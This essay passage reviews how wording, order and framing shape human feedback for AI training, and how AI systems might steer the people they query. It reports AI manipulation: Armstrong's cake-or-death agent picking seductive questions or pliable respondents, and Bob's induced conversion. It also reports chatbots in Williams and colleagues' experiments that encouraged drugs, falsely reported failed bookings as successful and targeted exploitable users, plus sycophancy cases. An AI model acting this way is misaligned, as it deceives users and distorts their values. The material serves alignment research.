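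Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to use the reading the algorithm assumed:

- **Showing the relevant figure.** Displaying either the points earned or a measure of the quality of the decisions moved people's answers towards that reading, though nobody had told them to use it.
- **Training.** Teaching people to calculate one of the figures also worked in the same game. In a new game, only those trained to count points so far kept to their reading. The others may have been tired, because their calculation was harder.
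- **Changing only the question.** This had significant effects for some readings and settings but not for others.

Each group in the training experiment had only ten people, who made 50 comparisons each. The statistical tests treat every comparison as separate evidence, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Training people to answer as the algorithm assumed didn't always improve what it learned. It learned good driving more often from people trained to judge decisions, but did comparatively badly with answers from people trained to count points.

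Unlike almost every other study of question wording, this experiment assigned participants their values. A coin was worth one point to everybody, whatever the question, so the changed answers show that people were applying the same values differently. Developers who ask about chatbot replies don't know the raters' values beforehand, so they can't tell whether a new question has helped people express those values or pushed them towards a convenient answer.

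Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most chatbot training compares single replies, where the two readings make little difference. The problem should matter more when people judge long tasks in which an AI makes many decisions.

In experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A rater might enjoy a sarcastic reply and still not want a chatbot to be sarcastic with everyone. Unless a form specifies whether raters should choose the reply they prefer or the one the AI should learn to prefer, the answers will be a mix of both.

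### A chatbot that interviews people about their values

Comparisons show which reply people chose but not why. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect the reasons directly. They recruited 500 people, representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation, and let each choose one of three requests to a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone asking about the weapons used in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

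The process had four steps:

1. GPT-4 asked the participant what a chatbot should consider when replying. If they gave a rule or a slogan, it asked what good the rule served, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so.
2. It summarised their answers on a *values card*, which lists what a person pays attention to when choosing. The participant could ask for changes.
3. The participant read three stories, also by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser.
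4. The researchers combined these votes into a *moral graph*, a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 percent of participants ended up with a values card, including people who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". Afterwards, 89 percent felt the process represented them well.

The 97 percent measures how often the interviewer could finish an interview, not how accurately it described someone's values. In the only full transcript published, a participant begins by saying that abortion is murder. GPT-4 asks whether consulting the Bible makes her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she says yes to both. Her card then mentions "feelings of loyalty and blessing", which she never brought up, and leaves out her concern for how other people feel.

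She accepts the card only for Christians, because she doesn't want a chatbot to encourage other faiths. GPT-4 replies that the card won't guide conversations with everyone and asks if she is satisfied with it. When she says no, it asks her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answers, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 then submits the card. It got her agreement by narrowing the question, although the project was meant to find values for a model that many people would use.

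One transcript can't show how often this happened. People's approval of their cards is some evidence that most were accurate, but the choice-blindness experiments found that people often accept and defend answers they never gave. When a new card closely matched an existing one, the researchers showed the participant the existing card instead. 95 percent said it represented them well, which means either that the matching was very good or that people are easily satisfied by a sympathetic description.

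Another result has the same ambiguity. Participants saw a mixture of cards from their own scenario and the other two, and picked the ones they thought would be wise to apply. They chose 38.2 percent of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3 percent of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are so general that people find them agreeable in any situation.

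The method also makes agreement more likely by defining in advance what counts as a value. Rules and political positions don't count, so GPT-4 keeps asking questions until it gets a different kind of answer. Someone who thinks the rule against killing is all that matters can't put that on a card. This may explain some of the agreement the project found on abortion.

The stories may have influenced people even more. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. In one, a person who wanted to instil discipline realises that curiosity can be a more powerful source of growth. A reader who agrees may be responding to the story's argument. Someone could easily write the opposite story, in which a parent learns that curiosity fades without discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

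To find out how much the interviewer influences people's answers, researchers could randomly assign each participant to one of two interviewers with different instructions. One might ask about moments when the participant felt they had chosen well, and the other about things they would never do. The researchers could also show half the participants each story in reverse. If the same values still came out as wisest, they would probably be the participants' own.

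Asking the public for written rules doesn't avoid wording and order effects. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic asked Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot on the online platform Polis. Klingefjord and colleagues repeated that exercise with 300 people as a comparison. It began with 25 ready-made statements and the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" The word "rules" suggests a particular kind of answer, and the ready-made statements give people examples to follow. Different starting statements might well have produced different principles.

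### Language models as stand-in respondents

Developers increasingly get feedback from language models instead of people because it is much cheaper. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 agreed with the majority human view of two replies almost as often as another person did (60.5 versus 62.7 percent). Its ratings matched its comparisons 42 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for people.

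Although the totals were similar, GPT-3.5 gave a tie in 47 percent of comparisons, while people did in 31 percent. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its preference changed, so some of those ties were order effects. People also gave many replies the top rating of 7, which GPT-3.5 rarely did.

Li (2025), in *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation*, argues that language models are sensitive to order because they process text in sequence. Each word can draw only on the words before it, so changing the order of the possible labels can change the result. If Li is right, an order effect in a model may have a different cause from one in a person, who might be thinking about fairness or trying to be consistent.

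Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested framing on a large scale. They gave three small language models thousands of dilemmas about ethics, medicine, law and conflicting personal duties, and then rewrote each one in ways meant to preserve the facts. They also tested simple paraphrases, to see how often the models changed their decisions when only the words were different. These are averages across the three models:

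| What the rewriting did | Decisions that changed | Changed after a simple paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasised values on the other side | 41% | 20% |
| Contrasted short-term and long-term consequences | 30% | 20% |
| Made one option more vivid | 13% | 15% |

Hwang and colleagues report that 28.6 percent of decisions changed overall, but paraphrasing alone changed about 18 percent. Framing therefore added roughly 10 points on average, and vividness added nothing. They also designed the framing to work against each model's first choice, which should produce more changes than a frame chosen at random.

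Some of the rewritten dilemmas may not have kept the facts the same. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A person could reasonably censor the first and allow the second. This is emphasis framing at best, and a model that ignored the difference would be misinterpreting the text.

The researchers report similar patterns in larger and commercial models. Prompt instructions meant to make the models less sensitive to framing made the problem worse, so developers can't assume that telling a model to ignore the wording will work.

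These results show that wording affects language models' answers, but not that it affects them the same way it affects people's. To replace human respondents, a model would have to change its answers on the same questions as people do, in the same direction and by about the same amount. Researchers could test this by running the same split-ballot experiments on a model and a random sample of people, preferably new experiments, since the famous ones are probably in the model's training data. A model whose answers were consistent across "forbid" and "allow" wordings might look more rational than people, but it would predict survey results poorly.

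### Remedies and the faults they address

Different faults in the data need different remedies:

| Fault | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Raters favour whichever reply they see first | Randomise the position of the replies | Little, if the advantage is the same for every reply |
| A wording favours one kind of reply | Assign several wordings at random | A choice between wordings that give different results |
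| Ratings and comparisons favour different systems | Use both formats, in training and in testing | A choice between formats |
| Raters get tired or careless | Shuffle the items and keep sessions short | Mistakes that raters make consistently |
| An interviewer leads people to an answer | Randomise the interviewer's instructions and ask again later without the interviewer | Influences common to all the instructions |

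Randomising position works well because the errors cancel out. If 60 percent of people prefer reply A, and appearing first adds 10 points, A gets 70 percent when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second, which average to the correct 60 percent.

Randomising the wording shows the developer whether answers depend on it. If the flattering reply is chosen 45 percent of the time with one wording and 55 percent with the other, the average of 50 percent is not the answer to either question. Once developers know about the disagreement, they can decide which question they meant to ask, or train the AI only on preferences that hold under both wordings. Kern and colleagues similarly recommend varying the layout, because none of the five they tested was clearly the best.

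Such a test needs fewer comparisons if the effect is large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two wordings, a developer needs about 400 independent comparisons with each. For a 2-point difference, the developer would need nearly 10,000 with each, and more if the same raters make many of the comparisons.

Repeating a question unchanged helps show how much of a difference in answers comes from the way the question is presented. Suppose 28 percent of raters change their preference when they see the same pair again in a different format. If 20 percent change it even when the format stays the same, the new format probably accounts for only about 8 points. Bansal and colleagues could have interpreted their 14 percent of reversals much more confidently with such a retest.

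All these checks require a record of the exact question, the layout, the order of the items and any instructions raters received. Kern and colleagues suggest that poor records may explain why researchers had trouble recreating ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures. The same could happen with human feedback. If a dataset records only that 55 percent of raters chose the flattering reply, later users can't tell whether those raters found the reply useful or just liked it.

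## AI systems that can choose what to ask

Most of the raters in these studies answered questions written in advance. A chatbot can word its questions differently for each person and choose which topic to raise first, which gives it more influence over the answers than a pollster has.

In the 1948 reporters experiment, a pollster using one question order for everyone could get at most 73 percent to say yes. An AI system that could predict which order would work on each person could get between 73 and 100 percent, because it would lose only the people who would say no in both orders. If it were used to get no answers instead, it could reduce the share saying yes to between 10 and 37 percent. No real system predicts people that well, so these figures are outer limits.

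### Cake or death

Stuart Armstrong, whose proof with Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes, has described how an AI system might start choosing questions for the answers they produce, even if nobody intended it to. In his example, the system has to do whatever people value but doesn't know whether that is cake or death. The argument goes like this:

1. The AI can ask in two ways. A dull question gets the answer "cake", and a seductive one gets the answer "death".
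2. The AI assumes that people answer rationally. No simple ranking of cake and death fits both answers.
3. A ranking that also mentions the question does fit. People value cake in a world where they heard the dull question, and death in a world where they heard the seductive one.
4. The AI decides which question to ask, so it can choose between these worlds. If death is easier to supply than cake, it asks the seductive question and starts killing.

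In this table the numbers are invented. The AI can bake one cake or cause three deaths with the same effort, and it counts one point for each unit of whatever people say they value:

| Question | Answer | Points for one cake | Points for three deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | "Cake" | 1 | 0 |
| Seductive | "Death" | 0 | 3 |

The best plan is to ask the seductive question, followed by three deaths. A designer might try to prevent this by treating the question as an action of the AI rather than part of the world that people have preferences about. Armstrong replies that a spoken question is just vibrations in the air, which a fitted ranking can include as easily as cakes.

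The last step, however, depends on the table's assumption that a point is worth the same in both worlds. The answers show that people prefer cake to death after the dull question and death to cake after the seductive one, but not that three deaths after the seductive question are better than one cake after the dull one. If a point were worth only a quarter as much after the seductive question, three deaths would be worth 0.75 points and the AI would ask the dull question. The AI could ask people beforehand which question they would rather hear, but that question also has a dull and a seductive version. So a system that takes every answer at face value may end up manipulating people, depending on how its designers compare the two worlds.

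An everyday example would be a shop's chatbot that can't tell whether a customer wants a refund or a voucher. If vouchers are easier to issue, and customers accept them when asked sympathetically enough, the chatbot can satisfy more of customers' reported preferences by asking that way.

An earlier version of the problem, *cake or death*, has the opposite result. The AI thinks the answers "cake" and "death" are equally likely, so it values each cake and each death at 0.5. Causing three deaths immediately is therefore worth 1.5. If it asks first, it expects to end up with either one cake (0.5) or three deaths (1.5), an average of 1, so it doesn't ask. The mistake is that the AI judges the future by values it expects to revise. If it uses the values it will have after the answer, asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and it asks. But the answer "death" is then worth 3 and "cake" is worth 1, so the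 AI has a reason to prefer the answer "death".

An AI system may be able to get the answer it prefers without a loaded question, by choosing whom to ask. In *cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, the AI can put the same question to Happy Harry, who says "cake", or to Gory Gertrude, who says "death". There are a hundred Harrys and one Gertrude, but an AI that finds deaths easier to supply would ask Gertrude. *Proper value learning through indifference* adds that a system could steer its own conclusions through something as simple as the order in which it processes evidence.

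### When a conversation is also brainwashing

Most people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, but object to brainwashing. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, points out that such a conversation could become a form of brainwashing. No human can rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes, but an AI might be able to.

If an AI asked people whether a conversation that could influence them was acceptable, they would say yes. But they would be thinking of the kinds of conversation they already know, and it is hard to tell how much their approval depends on that. This is a problem for any system that relies on stated preferences, including preferences about how it may influence people. Telling people how the conversation would affect them would help, but nobody knows what the effects would be.

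### Preferences that the AI can change

The people in Armstrong's example have no preferences between one question and the next. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) covers the more general case in which a person's preferences develop over time and the AI's actions can affect them.

At each step *t*, the world is in some state and the person is in a cognitive state, written θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's action can change both. A reward function R_θ scores what happened at that step as a person in state θ would judge it. The AI maximises the total score over *H* steps, and its designers have to decide which θ does the judging:

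| Preferences that count | θ used at every step | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | θ at the start | Holds people to views they might have outgrown |
| Current | θ at that step | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final | θ at the end | Ignores any objection they had before they changed |

In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He doesn't want to see them, but seeing them once will turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. If each showing is scored by the preferences Bob has at the time, the first scores minus 100 points and each later one scores plus 100. The total is zero after two steps, so converting Bob is worthwhile if the AI plans for three steps or more. If his final preferences are used instead, one step is enough, since the converted Bob approves of his own conversion.

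Using Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one, and lead him back if he began to change his views. Using initial preferences doesn't even prevent the AI from influencing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and he becomes a poet but hates it.

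Recommender systems trained to get clicks resemble the version with current preferences, because people click on what they want at that moment. Training chatbots on human feedback is closer to the version with final preferences, because people judge a reply after they have read it and it has affected them.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows exactly what the person wants at every step and how that will change, so better surveys wouldn't remove the drawbacks.

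### Fixing the question in advance

Designers can stop an AI from choosing between a dull wording and a seductive one by writing the question beforehand and not letting the AI alter it. But whoever writes the question still chooses the wording, so designers should assign several wordings at random, as they can with human feedback.

The rule has to cover more than the question, because an AI that must ask an approved question can still choose whom to ask, chat with them first, or wait until they are tired. A fixed survey at the end of a free conversation controls very little, so the AI that has the conversation shouldn't also decide who answers the survey and when.

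### Rewarding information instead of agreement

Another approach is to reward the AI for learning what people value, whatever the answer turns out to be. Suppose the AI thinks people are equally likely to value cake or death, and the dull question gets an accurate answer nine times in ten. The answer "cake" then raises its estimate of the probability that people value cake to 90 percent. If everybody answers "death" to the seductive question, whatever they value, the estimate stays at 50 percent and the AI earns no reward for asking.

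Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, reports that the problem can be fully solved for agents that hold probabilities over possible values in the right way, but adds that general agents of this kind are not yet known. An AI can choose questions that favour the easier task even if it can't expect its beliefs to shift in a particular direction. Suppose it will learn tomorrow whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, with even odds, and can then pick the question that returns the easier one. Today it correctly gives each answer a probability of 50 percent, but it will always conclude that the easier task is the right one. To rule this out, *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* adds a condition on statements that link values to facts, such as "the right task is the hard one". If the AI knows that an action would lead it to believe such a statement, it must already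 believe it without taking the action.

These solutions also depend on the AI having an accurate model of how people respond to each question. If its model initially assumes that the seductive question brings out what people really feel, it will rate that question as more informative. And if designers measure what the AI has learned by how well it predicts people's later answers, it can score well by making those answers more predictable. In the Swedish choice-blindness experiments, people often repeated an altered answer a week after accepting it, so designers could mistake an answer the AI had planted for one that people already held.

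Armstrong's paper also considers an *indifferent* agent, which has nothing to gain from the answer. In the cake-or-death table, designers could add 2 points whenever the answer is "cake", so that both questions lead to 3 points. The AI would then have no reason to ask the seductive question, but also no reason to avoid it.

### Penalising induced change

Designers could instead penalise the AI for changing what people want. Carroll and colleagues test a strict version, in which the AI may satisfy people's current preferences only if those preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of their examples, the AI can then only do nothing. They also propose a looser rule, which lets the AI influence a person if every version of that person it could bring about prefers the result to the AI doing nothing. The AI would still do nothing in Bob's case, because Bob before his conversion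 and Bob after it would disagree about conspiracy theories.

Shortening the AI's planning horizon is easier but unreliable. An AI that plans one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob if his current preferences count. But the same AI will show people clickbait, because it ignores that they will trust it less tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues also prove that lengthening the horizon can make things worse. In a simple class of cases with two possible sets of preferences, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause an irreversible change in preferences if people would be more satisfied in the long run after it.

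Any penalty of this kind needs a baseline, which is what the person would have wanted without the AI. This baseline makes sense for someone with a settled view, and researchers could estimate it from a randomly chosen group that never talks to the AI. But people who construct a preference as they answer may have had none before the question. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) concludes from the research on constructed preferences that asking is itself an intervention. A strict penalty would therefore forbid the AI from asking such people anything.

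Kanwal and Tran would allow AI systems to affect people's values as long as the changes are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. This avoids the absurd result of forbidding an AI to inform anyone. Jordan and colleagues changed people's answers by telling them how little of the budget goes on foreign aid, and few would want to ban that. But someone would have to ask people questions to check that they accept the change on reflection.

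### Manipulation learned from user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether training produces such behaviour. The researchers trained small language models as chatbots, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they retrained the chatbots on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

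Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged users to take drugs or steal if they rated encouragement more highly. When a tool for booking tickets failed, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training, the lying stopped, but the chatbot began talking users out of the trip. Without being told to, it asked, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" This is close to Armstrong's seductive question, because it makes the user want something that the chatbot can supply.

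In another version, only 2 percent of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. It scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward this behaviour. They acknowledge that some of the scenarios were also unrealistic. In one, users who took up a harmful habit on the chatbot's advice always had a good experience and gave it better ratings. But the same result can occur with few exploitable people, as long as the chatbot can tell who they are.

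In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and that this had helped weaken the training signal that kept flattery in check. In an experiment that Myra Cheng and colleagues reported later that year, people rated flattering replies as better, even though those replies made them surer they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make up.

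In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot for cases in which the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, lead them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or get them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects. The researchers saw only the conversations, so the study doesn't show that anyone's values changed, but it suggests that a chatbot trained on such ratings would learn to have more conversations of this kind.

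### How far AI systems can persuade people

The best evidence on how much a chatbot can change people's views comes from experiments on open persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had thousands of people in Britain discuss a policy by text with either an AI or a human, without telling them which. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. These are the average shifts towards the persuader's position, compared with people who chatted with an AI about something non-political:

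| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), randomly assigned chatbots different instructions and also linked the number of claims to persuasion.

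This is persuasion by argument, or at least by information. It differs from a wording effect because a person who changes their mind after hearing 37 facts can say what changed it. But inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people hardly noticed which persuaders had made more errors.

When the researchers contacted people again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so current systems fall far short of the ten-minute brainwashing that Armstrong imagined. Nobody has tested what repeated conversations over several months would do.

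Writing assistants can influence people's views just by suggesting text. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggested continuations favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues then tested other issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. The assistant changed people's views more than reading similar suggestions as text did, and warning people about the bias didn't reduce the effect.

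The comparison with plain text suggests that the effect comes partly from taking part in the writing, not just from reading arguments. People who accept a suggested sentence may come to see it as their own opinion, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended altered answers. But participants were surveyed right after writing, so the change may have been as brief as most of the AI's effect on policy views.

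### Wording, order and commitment when an AI asks

Researchers have tested sequential commitment with an AI directly. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots try to get people in Britain to sign real petitions, on subjects such as pig farming and child poverty. In one condition, the chatbot led people up a ladder of commitments, from shared values to stated intentions to an explicit pledge. These are some of the eight strategies, with the increase in signing compared with a neutral conversation:

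| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined | 23.7 points |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Ladder of commitments | 20.6 points |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

Commitment itself can't explain most of the ladder's effect, because a conversation full of facts produced nearly four fifths of it. The remaining 4.4 points are about as large as the margin of error for two groups of 1,000 people. A difference this small fits the small average effect of foot-in-the-door requests between humans.

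The petition experiments also separate action from opinion more clearly than the older studies did. Presenting facts about the issue was the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. A strategy's effect on support for the petition didn't predict its effect on signing. The increase in signing came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition, so the chatbots seem mostly to have got people to act on a view they already held.

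Wording effects also appear when a chatbot asks the questions. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) gave 1,648 people six standard decision problems in a chat. People's choices depended on how the chatbot described the options and whether it presented one as the existing arrangement. Some people first had to answer complicated questions, such as comparing musicians whose fees and ratings were defined in terms of one another, and this made some of these biases stronger. An AI could therefore make people easier to influence by asking tiring questions first.

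Pilli and Nallur scripted the chatbot, so it did not choose what to say. They also tested whether language models could predict each person's choice from the earlier conversation and some personal details. The results were mixed, though including the conversation improved the predictions in several cases. Pilli and Nallur hope that designers will use such predictions to help people decide more carefully. A system could also use them to choose the wording most likely to sway each person.

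*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) comes closer to emphasis framing. It gave chatbots the same facts about public spending but had them stress either pacifist or fiscally conservative values. The experiment was small and exploratory, and some opinions moved away from the chatbot's framing. *Can AI interview?* (2026) randomly assigned people to an AI or a human interviewer with identical instructions, so it tests the effect of who asks the questions but not of how they are asked.

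There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI chose the wording or order of its own questions to get a particular answer about someone's values. Researchers could run one by training one chatbot to get people to say yes to a policy and another to get them to say no, allowing both to ask questions but not to state facts or opinions. They would compare the answers with those of people who were asked a fixed question. Asking everyone the fixed question a month later would show whether any difference lasted.

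### What the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four conditions hold:

- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
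- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

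The ban would probably cover the chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. But the condition about harm excludes most of the effects a question can have. If an AI gets someone to support national service by asking about teenage crime first, that person has only answered a survey. The effect could still matter if a government acted on a million such answers, but it would be hard to show that any one of them caused significant harm.

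AI companies' own rules are broader and have no such threshold. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, prohibits them from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own and counts selective emphasis as steering. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework and left it to its other policies, but that September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tests for.

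Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. It adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This test works well when the choice of question is deliberate. A chatbot that asked about American reporters first because this makes people more likely to favor admitting Russian ones would have to say so, and people could then take it into account.

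Disclosing motives works less well for habits that a model has picked up in training. When Williams and colleagues had their trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A model that reasons this way could disclose its motives for asking a question and still be wrong about them.
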